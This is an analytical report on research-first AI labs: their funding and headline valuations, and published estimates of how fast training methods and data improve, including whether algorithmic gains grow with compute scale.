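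The SSI deal shows how little outsiders may learn about a lab's funding. SSI and Nvidia did not publish the financial terms, and the $5 billion figure comes from press reports. SSI also gets access to a large number of Nvidia chips, but the companies haven't said how much it will pay for them. SSI's earlier funding is uncertain too. 智东西 cites the data company PitchBook's figure of $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, while *The Virgin Unicorns* gives $3 billion.

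Headline valuations can mislead too. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step* describes deals in which a lead investor buys shares at one price and others pay far more, often within weeks. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* gives the example of Starcloud, a startup that wants to put data centres in space. Starcloud announced raising $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, but the lead investor, Benchmark, had bought the first part of the round at a valuation of $250 million, only days before the others invested at the higher one.

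Newcomer doesn't give the size of each part. If Benchmark had paid $50 million and the others $120 million, the investors together would have got about 29% of the company for $170 million. Their average valuation would have been about $590 million, little more than half the headline figure. Starcloud isn't a research-first lab, and neither Flapping Airplanes nor SSI is reported to have raised money this way. If Flapping Airplanes' lead investors did get a lower price, the chance of success they need to break even would be below 2%.

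### Nothing to measure

Investors in a research-first lab often can't track its sales as they would an ordinary startup's, so they have to rely on the founders' word, and the founders may not say much. *The Virgin Unicorns* quotes an investor who called a Thinking Machines Lab presentation "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati couldn't answer questions about what the lab was building. The investor Howard Marks calls such investing "lottery-ticket thinking."

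Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital raised a different problem. He told Clark that he expects the vast majority of these labs to produce something only slightly better than what already exists, and that slightly better products "don't matter." This is a serious objection to a lab that hopes to overtake OpenAI, but less convincing for one that plans, as Flapping Airplanes does, to sell its methods to companies with far more chips. Even so, a lab that sells small improvements is unlikely to become worth $300 billion.

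Supporters can answer that OpenAI would also have looked like a bad investment for years. It released ChatGPT, its first mass-market product, seven years after its founding, and its revenue passed $10 billion within three years of that release. A long wait can therefore pay off, but investors can't use this example to distinguish the next OpenAI from a lab that will still have nothing to sell in seven years.

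### The share falls of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, soon after Flapping Airplanes raised its $1 billion, but investors kept funding private AI companies. Noeri announced its $110 million in November and Hiverge its $40 million in December. Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reported on 23 November that Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, had raised a record $5 billion. These deals are weak evidence that the falls had no effect, since investors often agree terms weeks before an announcement, and Isomorphic can show investors drugs rather than a new theory of learning. Eluri also reported that investors were becoming choosier and said an AI label was no longer enough. One month of deals is too little to show whether research-first labs will have to accept lower valuations.

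Labs that still have to buy a large cluster are the most exposed to lower valuations. In the earlier example, Flapping Airplanes sold $20 billion of shares at a $20 billion valuation and was worth $300 billion if it succeeded. If both valuations were a quarter lower, the chance of success that the October investors would need to break even would rise from 4% to about 6%.

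## How fast methods have improved, and how much of it is data

Anyone assessing a research-first lab needs to know how quickly methods improve without it. If the whole field's methods become ten times more efficient each year, a lab that discovers a tenfold gain is one year ahead. If they become 25% more efficient each year, the same discovery puts the lab about ten years ahead. Published estimates span more than this range, partly because the data behind them is poor and partly because some count better training data as progress in methods.

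### Two ways to estimate the rate

Most estimates come from data on released models, not from experiments. For each model, researchers need the release date, the training compute and a measure of capability. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so long and reliable records are rare.

The simpler approach is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and then note each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If the first model took 10^24 FLOP and the one that used the least compute two years later took 10^22, the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

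This approach is easy to understand but depends on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a roughly 240-million-fold saving (5^12) in a year. That rate is implausible, but less obvious accidents of timing can distort a trend line in the same way.

The other approach is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla scaling law. They replaced N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens, with "effective" quantities that grow with the date, even if the real ones stay the same:

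N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the time in years since a starting date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If each were 0.5, effective compute would grow by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7, every year. This approach uses far more models than a trend line does, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on the accuracy of the formula.

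### From 3 to 60 times a year

Ho and colleagues applied their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting standard collections of English text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to 3. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

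In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that places models on a single capability scale, Ho and colleagues used a different formula:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, in three generations of its Llama family. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

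The result depends heavily on k, because if compute helps less than expected, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Estimating k from the third Llama generation alone gives a gain of 20 times a year. Estimating it from all the models with known compute gives a gain of 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. The paper also tracked the model that reached a fixed capability with the least compute, which gave a median gain of 10 times a year and individual results from 2 to 400 times.

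The highest well-known estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers a series of capability levels and tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least training compute. The median gain across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The final estimate, which also takes other research into account, is about 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

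MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Copying and distillation both speed this up, so catch-up may be much faster than the rate at which new methods advance the frontier.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast catch-up can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about an eleventh of the training compute, a rate that would cut the compute needed nearly 50-fold in a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as many tokens on the same set of tests, so Alibaba had moved some of the computation from training the model to running it.

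Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a 10-fold improvement a year across all training, including the reinforcement learning and other tuning after pre-training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He described the evidence as shoddy and said his guess might change from day to day. There is no published data on how much compute most developers spend after pre-training, so nobody can properly measure progress in that stage.

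The cost of using models is falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Lower prices help a small lab's customers, but the lab can't use this estimate to work out how much compute it will need for training.

### Are all labs equally good?

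The formula in the 2024 paper assumes that every lab's methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. The mistake matters because labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

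Suppose a lab with excellent methods trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a lab with weaker methods needs 10^25 FLOP to match it in the same year. A researcher who assumed that the two labs' methods were equally good would conclude that ten times the compute had made no difference. The researcher would then underestimate the benefit of compute and give better methods too much credit for the industry's progress. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the researcher would instead overestimate the benefit of compute and give better methods too little credit.

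Whitfill found a sign that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where methods stay the same, the exponent that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit to released models gave about 0.04. The yearly rate is a fraction with this exponent on the bottom, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. (The original Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 would make it seven times too high.)

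If the ninefold error in the growth rate applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13%.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, when true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% if labs with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% if they tended to use more. These estimates depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

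Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year, because different approaches suggest that rate. He also directly compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

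Another way to answer the objection is to allow for differences between labs. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula has separate terms for compute, release period and developer. They found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for its efficiency, used it only 2.3 times as efficiently.

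After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is a little over 3 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate and far above 13%. This weakens Whitfill's objection but doesn't remove it, because efficiency also varied within companies. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for date, the most efficient tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. The bias remains if developers choose how much compute to give each model partly by how well its recipe is working.

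The same analysis gives little reason to expect that better methods alone will put a lab in the lead. The best model in the first part of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of such frontier models to compute. Methods mattered much more for small models, where the major developers cut the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of 50.

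However, the compute figures for the largest closed models are outsiders' estimates, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models. When ten of them were included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

### Better data or better algorithms?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by algorithms alone, since both models use the same basic design, the Transformer.

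The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, generate text designed to teach particular skills, and pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

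Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, have nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but do far better on benchmarks. Millidge also cites the small Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text. They may help explain Microsoft's high position in Mertens and colleagues' results, because their measure of a developer's efficiency includes its data as well as its algorithms.

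Better data can also raise benchmark scores without making a model better at everything, because developers choose training data for the skills they care about, and benchmarks measure many of those skills.

Better training data may explain part of the spread in the estimates. Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it does little to reduce a model's error on a fixed collection of ordinary text. The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year used that kind of error to measure progress, so it probably missed most of the benefit of better data, while the higher estimates mostly rely on benchmarks.

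### Testing recipes and data separately

In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that separates the effects of data from those of algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe covers choices such as the model's architecture, how training adjusts its weights, and how large the adjustments are at each stage. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully documented open model.

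The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains the pages from whole-web scrapes that a trained filter predicts will improve a model.

The researchers trained models from scratch, pairing old and new recipes with old and new text, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use prediction error because some text collections are easier to predict than others.

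At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These are yearly factors of about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

Recipes and data affected scores almost independently. At a budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a formula that added a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. A lab that improves either its recipe or its text can therefore expect the improvement to help with most choices of the other.

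The compute savings from newer recipes and newer text overlapped more than the scores suggest. If the two gains multiplied, the newest recipe and text together would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. But the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years.

They think better recipes mattered mainly for making very large training runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting the work into the chips' memory. A small experiment can't detect that benefit, or any other gain that grows with compute, and their largest budget was a three-millionth of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that the frontier developer used in the earlier example.

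The benefit of better data may shrink as models grow. A small model can store little, so the choice of pages it learns from matters a great deal. A large model has room for mediocre text too, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it. The tests also consist largely of questions in ordinary English, which favours the newer collections. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than OpenWebText, but might have done better on tests of programming or medicine.

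The experiment left out synthetic text, expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2024. It is therefore good evidence that better data filtering improved small models more than better training recipes did, but not that data accounts for three-quarters of the progress in frontier models.

### Other small-scale evidence

A competition to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a similar figure for algorithms. Entrants must reach a fixed error using the same data and the same eight Nvidia chips, with a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* calculates that the winning methods of early 2026 needed about a thirtieth of the compute that GPT-2's 2019 methods would have needed. That is a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 if better data is included. Some of the entrants'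 methods work only at this size, so the figure for generally useful methods may be lower.

Gundlach disagrees in part with the view that most progress comes from data. Modern text lets a small GPT-2 reach its original score on one common-sense test with about a tenth of the training tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small collection many times over, which wastes compute. It could have saved much of that compute by gathering more text of the same quality and using each page once. Gundlach estimates that better text quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. The rest came from knowing how much data to use and how to use it, which could count as either data or method.

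Byrnes also reaches a low figure for algorithms, using a different method. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips. These are guesses, and he says he has no experience of training language models. Excluding hardware, the factors multiply to a 100-fold gain over seven years, or nearly 2 times a year.

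On that basis, Byrnes doubts the guess in Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay that methods become about 4 times as efficient each year, which would make them 16,000 times as efficient after seven years. Byrnes suspects that frontier developers count some work twice. For example, a larger cluster may waste more chip time at first, until engineers make it as efficient as the smaller one was. An engineer might call that a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips should not count it again. Amodei may have meant only that progress had recently sped up, and he has seen far more of the evidence than Byrnes.

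### How many years is a 30-fold gap?

In the earlier example, a small lab had a thirtieth of a frontier developer's compute. The number of years of progress that gap represents is the logarithm of 30 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. With a threefold yearly gain, the gap is log 30 / log 3, or about 3.1 years. With a tenfold gain, it is about 1.5 years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years for a 30-fold gain |
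|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.2 to 0.8 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 | 1.5 |
| *Rosetta Stone* paper | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 experiment | Recipes and data, small models | 1.57 | 7.5 |
| September 2026 experiment | Recipes only, small models | 1.24 | 16 |

If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the small lab can match today's frontier model in about three years by adopting everyone else's improvements, but the frontier developer will use them too. To catch up now, the small lab would have to discover by itself, and keep secret, as much as the whole field usually discovers in three years.

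A faster rate of improvement doesn't make that any easier, because the lab still needs a 30-fold gain. If methods improve 10-fold a year, the rest of the field will make the same gain in 18 months. Fast progress therefore shortens the lead a lab gets from a discovery, though it helps labs that are content to adopt other labs' methods.

The bottom row of the table applies most directly to a lab that is relying on a new algorithm rather than better data. At the pace of recipe improvements since 2019, a 30-fold gain would take about 16 years, so refining existing recipes is a poor plan for closing the gap. But every recipe in the experiment was a Transformer, so we can't infer from the result how much replacing the Transformer would help. Research-first labs such as Safe Superintelligence are looking for a change on that scale, and there have been too few such changes to calculate a yearly rate.

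Even a lab that makes such a discovery will need good data. Suppose its algorithm gives it a tenfold gain in efficiency, but its rival's private data gives a fivefold gain over any data the lab can get. If the two gains are independent, the lab is only twice as efficient overall, and a 30-fold gap in compute shrinks to 15-fold. The lab can match its rivals on filtered web text, which is free to download, but it can't easily match their expert demonstrations and practice environments for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

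Past gains from data may not continue, however. Most of the text collections in the September 2026 experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. If synthetic data and practice environments don't provide enough further gains, progress in data will slow, and a new algorithm will give its discoverer a larger lead than it would have in the past six years.

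## Whether algorithmic gains appear at small scale

Most published rates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every model size. Ho and colleagues built this assumption into their single scale of AI capability and left the alternative for future work. A method is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. For example, if such a method saves half the compute on a small model and 99% on a very large one, a small lab gains much less from it than its larger rivals do, and may not notice the advance in its own tests.

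The main evidence comes from experiments at MIT, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's best-known improvements and measured how much computation each one saved.

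### Removing one improvement at a time

The group started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They replaced one component with an older or alternative version, retuned the size of the training steps, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Older or alternative component | What the component does | Gain |
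|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-RMSNorm | Post-RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how training adjusts the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model where each token sits in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms signals between layers | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule | Older schedules | Shrinks the training steps over time | Under 1.05 |

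The improvements also increase efficiency less together than their separate results suggest. The group built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four of the components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. The group compares testing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

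Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from older networks to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this size. Other researchers' estimates suggest gains of up to 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, about 1.7-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3-fold from better data. Multiplying all of these gives a gain of about 80-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

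### LSTMs and Transformers

The group then checked whether the gains grow with compute. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly through a mechanism called attention.

Researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, all on web text. For each family, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the error and fitted a scaling law relating the remaining, reducible error to compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

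As compute grew, the modern and Retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate as each other, and so did Transformers trained with two different optimisers. Of the changes the group tested this way, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced a gain that clearly depended on scale.

### Why the gain grows

Suppose the old method, trained with compute C, has a reducible error of a × C^(−α), and the new method, trained with compute C′, has a reducible error of b × C′^(−β). The exponents α and β measure how quickly each method improves with compute.

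1. Set the two errors equal: b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α).
2. Solve for the compute the new method needs: C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).
3. Divide C by C′ to get the compute-equivalent gain: (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is C^0, or 1, and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute for as long as both laws hold.

For example, let α be 0.08, β be 0.10, and b be twice a. Then the gain is C^0.2 / 1,024.

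| Compute with the old method | Compute the new method needs for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.4 |
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 100 |

The new method would cut the compute needed by 99% at the size of a frontier model, but its advantage would not be visible in small tests. A researcher who tried it at 10^13 FLOP would find that it needed more than twice as much compute as the old method, and would probably drop it. At 10^15 FLOP, it would still not seem worth the effort.

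Larger differences in exponent occur in other fields. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a new recommendation system whose training exponent is about three times its predecessor's. At that ratio, ten times the compute improves the new system as much as a thousand times the compute would improve the old one. The ratio may not hold far outside the range of the experiments.

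### What the experiments imply for 2023

To compare their results with the estimate of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023. They found a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352.

Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised enlarging models much faster than their training data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at the same rate. Both recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models only the developers know whether they did.

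Because gains multiply, it is natural to measure each one's share of the total on a log scale. The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the total gain of 3,360 on that scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and better tokens could close most of that gap, since their estimated gains multiply to about 5, but the group considered those estimates too uncertain to include.

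Articles about the paper by Gundlach and colleagues often quote larger totals from its first version, which gave 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. The conference listing still shows 6,930. The current version includes larger LSTMs, and its estimate for the switch to Transformers is about half the original. The share of the gain that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is almost the same in both versions, so it is probably more reliable than the total.

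### The rate depends on the baseline

Suppose, as Byrnes does in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then spent seven years building larger Transformers without discovering anything new. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 sizes than at 2018 sizes, a researcher would report tenfold algorithmic progress, or about 39% a year, using LSTMs as the baseline, but none using the 2018 Transformer.

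The first version of the MIT study includes a similar calculation for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, regardless of size. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers is relevant to a lab deciding what to do next, since no lab's alternative is to go back to LSTMs.

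Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be the growing benefit of one or two old inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold. If developers had kept training at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, mostly because of the Transformer. Forethought converts these totals into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. But Gundlach's later article spreads the 155-fold gain over a longer period, 2012 to 2023, which makes the second doubling time about 18 months. By either estimate, progress at a small, fixed scale has been much slower than the headline rates.

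### Who gains most from an advance

A scale-dependent advance widens the gap between a small lab and a larger one when both adopt it. Suppose the small lab with 10^24 FLOP and the frontier developer with 3 × 10^25 both use the new method from the example above. Matching the small lab's result with the old method would take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of about 170-fold, and matching the frontier developer's would take 1.2 × 10^28, a gain of about 400-fold. The gap in effective compute, measured by the old method, has therefore grown from 30-fold to 70-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the small lab is now a quarter further behind, although its own model is far better than before.

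The measured effect was stronger than in this example. Epoch AI reads the first version's curves as showing that switching to Transformers gave a 6.3-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain grew about fourfold over a range of compute as wide as the gap between the two labs.

This makes it less likely that the spread of published methods will let groups with little compute catch up. But "small scale" in these experiments means budgets that a student could afford. A research-first lab that trains at 10^24 FLOP uses a million times as much compute as the 10^18 in Forethought's comparison, and already gets most of the benefit of Transformers. The slow rates at 10^18 are therefore more relevant to university groups than to a lab with a billion dollars.

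### How far the evidence reaches

The extrapolation is the weakest point. Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10^17 FLOP, while its conclusions reached 10^23, and called this "heroically extrapolating". In the example above, the gain grows tenfold between 10^20 and 10^25. The gain would grow only about sixfold if β were 5% smaller, and more than fifteenfold if β were 5% larger. The group's estimate of the effect of switching to Transformers halved when it revised its experiments, which suggests that errors of this size are realistic.

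The gap between Transformers and LSTMs may also partly reflect tuning. Developers have spent years learning how to train Transformers, and few people now know how to get the best from an LSTM. In the MIT experiments, switching off one setting that older LSTMs relied on cut the error of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows.

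The study also covers very few architectures. It treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one later estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10^20. In both estimates the gain grows with compute, although they differ on its size, since the larger figure is for the smaller budget. The MIT group may therefore have understated how much progress depends on scale.

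The experiments leave out data and everything after pre-training. Better data may help less as models grow, and Forethought mentions research which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter data at all. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, probably works better at scale. A model has to solve a problem some of the time before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. Forethought says there is no conclusive evidence yet. The answer affects how small a lab betting on reinforcement learning, such as Ineffable Intelligence, can make its test models.

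Despite these gaps, the basic finding is credible, though the exact total of 3,360 is much less certain. The slopes for LSTMs and Transformers differ within the range the group tested, and earlier research found a similar difference in speech recognition.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest behind the 1.6-fold yearly gain in the previous section, has a main track for a model with about 124 million parameters and a second track for one with about 350 million. Gundlach found that the two tracks improved by very similar factors. Most of the progress on the larger model came in essentially one step, when entrants copied the methods that had won on the smaller one.

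Training curves for a model with 1.5 billion parameters also show gains, though slightly smaller ones. That model is 12 times the size of the one in the main track and would normally take about 150 times as much compute to train. Many ordinary improvements therefore still work at a considerably larger scale, and a lab can find them using little compute.

Gundlach saw no strongly scale-dependent method among the contest's winners, but the rules make it hard for such a method to win because an entry must reach the target sooner at one fixed model size. A method that saves no compute on a small model but 90% on a huge one would never appear in the records. The contest rewards training settings chosen for that one size, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the winning ideas are unlikely to scale.

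The speedrun's 1.6-fold yearly gain almost exactly matches what the MIT experiments imply for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach calls the match "suspiciously close", and it is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. The difference may arise because speedrun entrants tuned their methods too closely to the contest, or because the MIT group missed some useful improvements.

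### Recognising a good idea in a small test

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted well-known advances by whether they depend on compute and found that the most important ones usually do. It advises researchers who suspect that an idea depends on compute not to expect its main benefits to appear in small experiments.

The history is less discouraging than that advice suggests. At the smallest size in the MIT experiments, an early-style Transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33). None of the later improvements came close to that. A lab with a few graphics cards would have noticed the most important scale-dependent advance of the period, even without knowing how much the benefit would grow.

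The Chinchilla correction is the better example of a hidden gain. It corrected advice from 2020 that had led developers to build models too large for their data. The correction made almost no difference at small sizes, and Byrnes suggests that developers discovered the mistake soon after it began to matter. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to small experiments, where choices such as how to count parameters and how gradually to start training had distorted the results.

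Forethought argues that extra compute can make up for a lack of research judgment. If someone invented the Transformer today and implemented it badly at large scale, it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and the gain would still be obvious. At small scale, the same implementation might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. A lab that can only run small tests therefore needs researchers who will persist with an idea despite unimpressive results.

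Small tests also overstate some gains. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Newer optimisers are a possible example. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues found that newer optimisers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4 for a model with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 for one with 1.2 billion. How carefully researchers tune the older optimiser used for comparison can shift these factors by 0.2 to 0.3, so tuning might explain some of the decline.

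A lab can reduce both kinds of error by testing an idea at several sizes and comparing slopes instead of single results. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University, shows that this requires many training runs at each size. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, and each model took less than an hour to train on one graphics chip. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a reliable scaling law. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256.

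Small models need many attempts because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But each attempt takes little compute. One training run for a model with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

The group tested the approach on whether a Transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after each main step of its calculation, a question the field took almost three years to settle. They used about 1,500 small runs, which together used as much computing as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and reached the accepted answer that the layers should come first. Models built this way were easier to tune and improved faster as they grew, over the sizes tested.

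Lourie and colleagues knew the accepted answer in advance, however, and their result depended on what they assumed about the error floor. The losing design overtook the other at a larger size when they fitted a separate floor for each, but never did when they assumed a common floor. Small runs provide very little information about where the floor is, so the researchers advise against choosing a method by extending its curve a long way. In their experiments, predictions held up over about a tenfold increase in model size, or a hundredfold increase in compute.

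That is enough to rule out many bad ideas and to find a method whose advantage is clearly growing, but not to show that a method that is better at 10^19 FLOP will still be better at 10^25. The approach is also limited to changes in the model or its training. If a lab changes the data, a lower prediction error no longer guarantees a more capable model, so labs whose main idea is better data can't rely on this approach.

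### Methods that suit small budgets

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past advances may have been scale-dependent because developers were looking for methods to use on ever larger clusters. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to study what works best on this year's budget. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university groups already do.

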